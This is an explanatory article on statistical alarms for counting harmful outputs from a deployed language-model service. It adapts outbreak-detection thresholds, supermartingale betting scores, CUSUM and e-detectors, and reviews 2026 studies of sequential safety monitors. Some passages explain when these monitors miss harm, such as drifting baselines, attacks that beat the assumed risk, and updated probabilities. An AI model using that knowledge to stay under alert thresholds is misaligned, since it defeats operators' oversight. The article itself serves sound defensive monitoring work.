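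If the operator corrects for a 5% drift, the harassment threshold moves to about 16% above the expected count. The actual increase between the two models was 13%, so the corrected alert would probably not trigger, even though 74,000 more people received harassing replies.

At this scale, it makes more sense for the operator to choose the smallest increase worth investigating, say 10%, based on how much harm it would do. The operator will then also investigate some ordinary drift, but each investigation will concern tens of thousands of additional harmful outputs.

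### How disease surveillance sets its thresholds

Health agencies have dealt with drifting baselines for decades. In England and Wales, an automated system has checked weekly laboratory reports for outbreaks since the early 1990s. *A Statistical Algorithm for the Early Detection of Outbreaks of Infectious Disease* (Farrington, Andrews and colleagues, 1996) describes the method, which uses regression to calculate a threshold for each organism and flags any organism whose count exceeds it. Austria, Denmark and Germany also use versions of it.

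*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* sets out the calculation. To judge this week's count, the original method takes the same week in each of the past five years, along with the three weeks before and after it. This deals with seasonal patterns. It then fits a trend to these 35 counts and estimates φ, the ratio of their variance to their mean, which it never sets below 1. Unusually high past weeks get less weight, so that old outbreaks don't raise the baseline. The threshold is

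U = μ × [1 + 2z√(φμ + e)/(3μ)]^(3/2).

Here μ is the expected count for this week, e is the variance of the estimate of μ, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to α on a normal curve (3.09 for α = 0.001). Poisson counts have a longer upper tail than a normal curve, but raising them to the power 2/3 makes their distribution almost symmetrical. The formula sets the threshold on that scale, and the power of 3/2 converts it back to a count.

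The formula works well on the invented service. With μ = 50, φ = 1 and no uncertainty about μ, it gives 73.4, so the operator investigates at 74, the same threshold the Poisson tail gives. If common shifts raise the variance to three times the mean, φ is 3 and the threshold rises to 93, while the negative binomial distribution gives 96. If the operator also has to estimate μ from thirty such days, e is 5 and the threshold is 94. The formula is an approximation, though, and lacks the Chernoff bound's guarantee.

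Allévius and Höhle apply the method to the monthly number of meningococcal infections of one type in Germany. For January 2008, a simplified version gave an upper limit of 21.1, and more refined versions gave about 24. The actual count was 13, so there was no alarm.

They also show that a simpler rule can raise far more false alarms than expected. One version of EARS, a method from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, raises an alarm when a count is more than three standard deviations above the average of the previous seven. If the mean and standard deviation were known, the false-alarm probability would be 0.13%. But seven counts give such poor estimates of both that the actual probability is 1.55%, even when the data are normally distributed. An AI operator who applied this rule to daily counts would have five or six false alarms a year instead of one every two years.

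### How well the method works

The original method also raised too many false alarms. In *An Improved Algorithm for Outbreak Detection in Multiple Surveillance Systems*, Noufaily, Enki and colleagues (2012) blamed this in particular on the method using too few past weeks and giving too little weight to weeks with high counts. If a method gives ordinary high counts little weight because it treats them as past outbreaks, its baseline is too low.

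*Comparison of Statistical Algorithms for the Detection of Infectious Disease Outbreaks* tested the original method against two revised ones on data with outbreaks at known dates. To create this data, it split twenty years of real weekly counts for each disease into a baseline and a series of outbreaks, moved the outbreaks forward by a year, and recombined the two. The intended false-alarm probability was 0.5%. Over 959 diseases, the original method raised false alarms in 1.63% of weeks, compared with 0.76% for the revised version that Public Health England adopted. The original method detected 57% of outbreaks, and the adopted version detected 51%.

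An AI operator could run the same test by adding the harmful outputs from a past jailbreak episode to the counts of an ordinary month. This would probably be more informative than detection probabilities calculated from a Poisson distribution, which assume that nothing else varies. In the disease study, false alarms were much more frequent for common diseases than for rare ones, as one would expect if shared shifts were larger than the methods allowed for.

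During the COVID-19 pandemic, five years of past data weren't available. *Adapting the Flexible Farrington Algorithm for daily situational awareness and alert system* (Simms, Charlett and colleagues, 2025) describes a daily version for 316 local areas in England. Its baseline came from a 42-day window that ended about two weeks before the day being tested, so an outbreak couldn't raise the threshold during its first two weeks. This version suits AI services better than the original because few models stay in use for five years.

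At first the daily version adjusted for the number of tests. In March 2021, schoolchildren began regular testing, and the number of tests rose sharply and then fell. The fall raised the proportion of positive results, and many areas received an unwarranted red rating. The agency then went back to using unadjusted case numbers.

The same thing can happen to an operator who divides harmful outputs by total traffic. If a million harmless requests arrive every day during a school term and stop in the holidays, the rate of harmful outputs per request will jump even though the number of harmful outputs hasn't changed. Adjusting the expected count for the volume of risky requests is safer, if the operator can measure that volume.

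### Responding to an alert

Each week, the English system checks more than 3,300 organisms at α = 0.005, which could produce as many as 16 false alarms. The agency ranks the flagged organisms by an *exceedance score* instead of dividing α by 3,300, and a team of epidemiologists discusses the list. The score is (count − μ)/(U − μ), which equals 1 at the threshold.

With the simple thresholds for a million replies, OpenAI's expected counts would give scores of 4.1 for hate, 2.9 for extremism, 1.9 for sexual content and 1.5 for sexual content involving minors. An operator should surely investigate the last category first, although it has the lowest score, and so should rank alerts by severity before looking at the score.

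vom Felde genannt Imbusch, Vietor and colleagues (2026), in *Requirements and Implementation Challenges of Automated Outbreak Detection Systems*, surveyed 21 European countries, all of which act on signals in their surveillance data. They typically verify the signal, investigate it, assess the risk, inform others and take measures if necessary.

An AI operator verifies an alert by checking whether the grader, the sampling or the traffic has changed. If none of them has, the operator then checks whether the extra harmful outputs share an account, a prompt or a category, and whether they began with a model update. Depending on what it finds, the operator might ban an account, patch one jailbreak or return to the previous model.

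The operator should also record how each investigation ended. Eleven of the 21 countries collect such feedback systematically, and eight of these use it for evaluation. With a daily α of 0.001, the probability of three false alarms in one year would be less than 1%. An operator who sees three should conclude that the expected count is wrong or that the outputs are not independent.

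## Monitoring the count continuously

An operator with a daily threshold of 74, the exact Poisson value for the hypothetical service, can check the count after every request without causing extra false alarms, because the day's total can only go up. The false-alarm guarantee no longer holds if the operator also moves the counting period, as with a rolling 24-hour window.

If nothing has changed and the count is Poisson, the total for a calendar day reaches 74 about once every 1,130 days. A rolling total for the last 24 hours reaches 74 about once every 135 days, because it counts all of a burst that calendar-day totals would split at midnight.

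A running total from the first day has the same problem as daily tests if the operator recalculates the threshold for the expected count so far and checks again after each request. The chances of a false alarm accumulate to roughly 3% between the end of the first day and the end of the first year. An operator who never stops checking is "predestined" to raise a false alarm, as *Hypothesis testing with e-values* (2024) puts it. In simulations in *Always Valid Inference* (2015), repeated checks raised the error rate to more than twice the intended level within 10,000 observations.

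People repeat tests designed for a single use even when they know they shouldn't. Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian (2022), in *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing*, report that Netflix engineers did this in the hope of catching faulty software early. Netflix therefore developed tests that allow any number of checks.

### A score that cannot grow on average

Let S_n be the number of harmful outputs among the first n requests, and let μ_n = p_1 + … + p_n be the expected count so far. The fixed-time derivation showed that exp(θS) averages at most exp(μ(e^θ − 1)). Dividing the first by the second gives a score that starts at 1:

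L_n = exp(θS_n − (e^θ − 1)μ_n).

Request n multiplies this score by exp(θX_n)/exp(p_n(e^θ − 1)). If the request's probability of getting a harmful output, given everything that happened before, is at most p_n, then the numerator averages no more than the denominator, as in the fixed-time derivation. With e^θ = 1.57 and a jailbreak attempt at p_n = 0.3, a harmful output multiplies the score by 1.32 and a refusal multiplies it by 0.84, for an average of 0.987.

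Probabilists call such a quantity a *supermartingale*, meaning that its expected next value, given everything that has happened so far, is no higher than its present value. It behaves like the wealth of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on harmful outputs at fair or slightly unfavorable odds.

*Ville's inequality* limits how rich this gambler can ever get:

P(L_n ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

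To see why, suppose the gambler stops on reaching 1,000 dollars. Stopping can't turn unfavourable odds into favourable ones, so the average wealth is still at most one dollar. By Markov's inequality, the gambler therefore reaches 1,000 dollars with probability at most 0.001. Jean Ville published the result in 1939. Many people credit it to Joseph Doob, although Doob repeatedly acknowledged Ville's priority, according to *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales*.

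### A line instead of a threshold

Taking logarithms turns the condition L_n ≥ 1/α into a straight line that the count must reach:

S_n ≥ ln(1/α)/θ + ((e^θ − 1)/θ) μ_n.

With α = 0.001 and θ = ln 1.57, the line is 15.3 + 1.264μ_n. After one day μ_n is 50 and the line is at 78.5, so the operator investigates at a count of 79, the same threshold that the mean-only Chernoff bound gives for a single day. But the probability that the count ever reaches the line, on that day or any later one, is also at most 0.001.

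Checking the count at all the other moments doesn't raise the bound, because the single-day bound is loose. If the count is Poisson, the probability that it reaches 79 by the end of the first day is only 0.000092, while the probability that it ever reaches the line is about 0.00086, just below the bound. *Time-uniform Chernoff bounds via nonnegative supermartingales* proves in general that, of all the lines through a given point, the best one has the same bound as a single check at that point.

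If harmful outputs rise to 1.5 times their normal level when monitoring starts, the count grows by 75 a day while the line rises by 63. The count starts 15.3 below the line, so it takes about 1.3 days on average to reach it. If harmful outputs double, it takes about ten hours. If they rise to only 1.2 times their normal level, the count grows by 60 a day and its average never reaches the line, though the count still crosses it by chance about one time in five.

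The line is much worse at detecting changes that come later. Each normal day, the count falls another 13 below the line. After 30 normal days it is about 411 below, and a rise to 1.5 times the normal rate then takes five weeks to set off the alert.

### What replaces independence

The bound holds even if requests are dependent, as long as the probability of harm from each request, given the past, is at most p_n. The operator can update p_n before every request. If a jailbreak has failed three times and the fourth attempt is therefore less likely to succeed, the old figure of 0.3 is still a valid upper limit. If the operator bans a user, that user's later requests never arrive, so they add nothing to μ_n.

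The guarantee fails if a successful attack makes later requests riskier and the operator doesn't raise p_n. Suppose an attacker finds a prompt that works with probability 0.9, but the operator still assumes 0.3. Each attempt then multiplies the score by 1.28 on average. After ten attempts, the average score is about eleven times as large, and the bound on the false-alarm probability has risen from 0.001 to about 0.011.

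A common shift causes a similar problem. If the expected count is 40 on half of all days and 60 on the others, but the operator always assumes 50, the probability of ever reaching the line is roughly 3%.

Updating p_n restores the guarantee, but the alert can then miss serious harm because it detects only harm that the operator didn't expect. In the example of five users whose prompts either always or never work, after one of them succeeds, the right probability for that user's next attempt is 1. Each further success then adds 1 to both S_n and μ_n and multiplies the score by 0.89, so 19 more harmful outputs make an alert less likely. An operator who updates p_n should therefore also set a limit on μ_n.

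The same condition on the past is also enough for a fixed day. Kuszmaul and Qi (2021), in *The Multiplicative Version of Azuma's Inequality, with an Application to Contention Analysis*, prove the simplified Chernoff bound with 2 + δ under this condition, which again gives a threshold of 80. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses each probability after seeing all earlier outcomes, provided that the probabilities can't add up to more than μ. A bound on counts that are too low instead requires each conditional probability to be at least the assumed one, as *Faster Dynamic (Δ+1)-Coloring Against Adaptive Adversaries* (2025) states.

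Operators cannot be certain that attackers will keep the day's total risk below a limit. *Dynamic (Δ+1) Vertex Coloring with Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) shows that the bound still holds if the probability of exceeding the limit is added to it. For example, if the total risk exceeds 60 on at most one day in 2,000, a threshold of 95 keeps the false-alarm probability at or below 0.001.

### Betting on several increases at once

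For Poisson counts, L_n is the likelihood ratio comparing harm at e^θ times its normal level with harm at its normal level. Abraham Wald's sequential test uses this ratio, and *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data* describes the test's use in monitoring drugs for side effects. Choosing a single θ therefore means choosing one size of increase to test for, here an increase to 1.57 times the normal level.

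The operator can instead divide the initial dollar among several bets, because an average of supermartingales is also a supermartingale. Suppose a third of a dollar goes on each of three increases of 1.2, 1.57 and 3 times. In the worst case, one bet has to reach 1,000 dollars on its own, so it must grow 3,000-fold. The table gives detection times estimated from average growth, assuming the increase begins when monitoring does.

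| Harm compared with normal | Single bet on 1.57 | Three bets |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | Not on average | 8.5 days |
| 1.5 times | 1.3 days | 1.5 days |
| 3 times | 4.2 hours | 3.0 hours |

The stake can also be spread over a continuous range of e^θ. In the last column of the next table, it is spread over all values above 1, in proportion to a gamma distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.32. The "single check" column gives the mean-only Chernoff threshold.

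| Time since the start | Expected count | Single check | Line | Gamma mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a day | 25 | 46 | 47 | 50 |
| One day | 50 | 79 | 79 | 82 |
| One week | 350 | 422 | 458 | 429 |
| Thirty days | 1,500 | 1,647 | 1,911 | 1,665 |

The mixture needs three more counts to trigger an alert on the first day, but 246 fewer by the end of the month. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018) derive mixtures for several kinds of data in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*. One of them gave intervals at most twice as wide as an ordinary single-use interval while the sample grew 100,000-fold.

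A mixture's sensitivity to small increases makes it equally sensitive to errors in μ. If the operator's estimate of 50 is 5% too low, the gamma mixture will raise a false alert after about five months on average. With the single line, the estimate can be up to 26% too low and the average count still never reaches the line. The single line may therefore be better for a service whose baseline drifts, even though it is less sensitive to small increases.

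### Restarting the bet

A new jailbreak can appear after months of quiet, when the original bet is nearly worthless. CUSUM (short for "cumulative sum"), which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by giving the gambler a new dollar whenever the old one has shrunk:

C_n = max(C_{n−1}, 1) × exp(θX_n − (e^θ − 1)p_n).

If the monitor keeps restarting with new dollars, some bet will eventually succeed by luck, so a false alarm is certain in the long run. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, prove that an alert at 1/α still gives an average of at least 1/α steps before a false alarm. Their proof doesn't require the observations to be independent or to follow a known distribution.

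The false-alarm guarantee depends on the length of a step. If every request counts as a step, an alert at 1,000 guarantees an average of 1,000 requests before a false alarm, which is about a minute and a half of traffic on the invented service. To guarantee an average of 1,000 days, the operator would have to set the alert level at about a billion, and a rise to 1.5 times the usual rate would then take about 3.9 days to detect instead of 1.3.

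A better solution is to add a new dollar only at midnight but still check after every request. *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* (Ramdas, 2026) shows that the limit on false alarms can follow any such schedule. With one new dollar a day and an alert threshold of 1,000, a false alarm takes at least 1,000 days on average. If harm rises to 1.5 times its normal level at midnight after a quiet month, the alert goes off in about 1.3 days instead of five weeks.

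A rule can average 1,000 days before a false alarm and still often raise one early. For example, a rule that raises a false alarm on the first day half the time, and otherwise waits 2,000 days, averages about 1,000 days. Ramdas proves that the betting construction excludes such rules, because the probability of a false alarm within t days is at most t/1,000, or 3% for the first 30 days.

CUSUM improves most on a daily threshold when the increase in harm is small but lasting. If harm rises to 1.25 times its normal level, the daily threshold of 74 takes about twelve days on average to raise an alert, while a CUSUM tuned to that increase takes about 4.8. For a rise to 1.5 times the normal level, a CUSUM tuned to that increase takes about 1.3 days, so halving the increase from 50% to 25% nearly quadruples the delay. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026), which uses CUSUM to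 monitor the accuracy of companies that host language models, also gives the rule of thumb that the delay grows with the inverse square of the change.

Hospitals already use CUSUM charts to monitor surgery. Each patient has a separate risk, just as each request has its own μ_n, and the hospital usually sets the alert level to suit its typical patients. Wittenberg (2022), in *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, examined more than 100,000 scenarios and found that the mix of patients considerably affects the false alarm rate. The alert level of 1/α is more cautious but remains valid when the mix changes, as long as the individual risks are correct.

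### Sequential monitors for language models

In *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, Xie (2026) argues that operators should watch deployed models with alarms of this kind, because users adapt to earlier replies and companies keep changing the models. The article contains no experiments, but other researchers tested sequential monitors in 2026.

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares sequential tests with a much simpler rule. Under this rule, a separate model scores an output for safety while the language model is still writing it, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a fixed threshold. The researchers used labelled examples to choose a threshold that would wrongly flag only a set share of safe outputs. The competing method, e-valuator, must learn how the scores are distributed at each step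 to convert them into a betting score.

They tested the monitors on mathematical solutions, on single harmful answers and on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harm. The fixed threshold caught more of the harmful single answers than any other monitor, while one version of e-valuator caught the largest share of harmful conversations. The threshold's alarms came earlier in the output. Detection depended heavily on the quality of the safety score. On the mathematical solutions, with false alarms limited to about 30%, monitors with a specialised scoring model caught more than 90% of the wrong answers, while those using the language model's own word probabilities caught about half.

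This finding concerns single outputs and conversations, not the total number of harmful outputs from a service. Conversations are short, so researchers can collect many complete ones and measure how often a safe one ever falls below the threshold. A service's running total is one long stream with no set end, and the operator has no similar streams to use for calibration. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) also deals with single outputs. Its CUSUM with a learned score detected the start of an invented passage after 11 to 13 tokens (words or parts of words), among the passages it caught. A simpler check of each token took 31 tokens.

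*Certified Adaptive Refresh* (Dubey and Huo, 2026) comes closer to monitoring a total. Its system answers each question with a set of possible answers, and a "miss" is a set without the correct one. The monitor bets that misses are more frequent than an allowance fixed before each question, and it continues the same bet when the operator replaces the model. In replays of real model scores with a 5% limit on false alarms, all 210 runs with a harmful change raised an alarm within 5,000 questions, and none of the 222 runs with a harmless change or no change did.

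In simulations with a normal miss rate of 10%, Dubey and Huo's default monitor detected a rise to 12.3% in 76% of runs. CUSUM and a related method detected it in at least 92%, but the researchers had configured them with the new rate in advance. Those two methods also used alert levels tuned for 5,000 questions, and over 20,000 questions they raised false alarms in 19% to 27% of runs, compared with 3.6% for a simpler version of the betting monitor. When the researchers set the allowance after seeing each outcome, false alarms rose to 15%, so an operator must fix p_n before grading the reply. Harmful outputs are harder to monitor than these misses because they are far rarer and there is no answer key.

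Other monitors lack a guarantee that holds over time. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) compared the latest 100 or 200 scores from a safety classifier with a reference sample. The monitor detected 87% of the changes, but these were drastic, mostly from harmless prompts to harmful ones. Its sliding window has the same weakness as the rolling 24-hour total, so Leong set the alert level by simulation. On more varied traffic, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until Leong recalibrated the monitor.

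Changing the model can also ruin the calibration. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) developed a CUSUM rule on GPT-4o-mini to detect drift within long conversations. When applied unchanged to two other models, the rule caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with one and 1 of 18 with the other.

An operator releasing a new model can avoid the baseline problem by running the old and new models at once. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) does this for software errors with a test that compares the counts from two versions and allows continuous checks. Suppose a random tenth of requests go to the new model. If the models are equally safe, each harmful output has a one in ten chance of coming from the new one, however risky the day's traffic is.

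With OpenAI's extremism rates for GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, that chance would be 39%. A bet on 39% would reach 1,000 dollars after about 24 extremist outputs on average, or roughly two million replies from the two models combined. The operator doesn't need to estimate μ, and a news event that makes all requests riskier affects both models alike. One persistent user could still set off the alert, so assigning each user to a single model and counting each affected user only once is safer.
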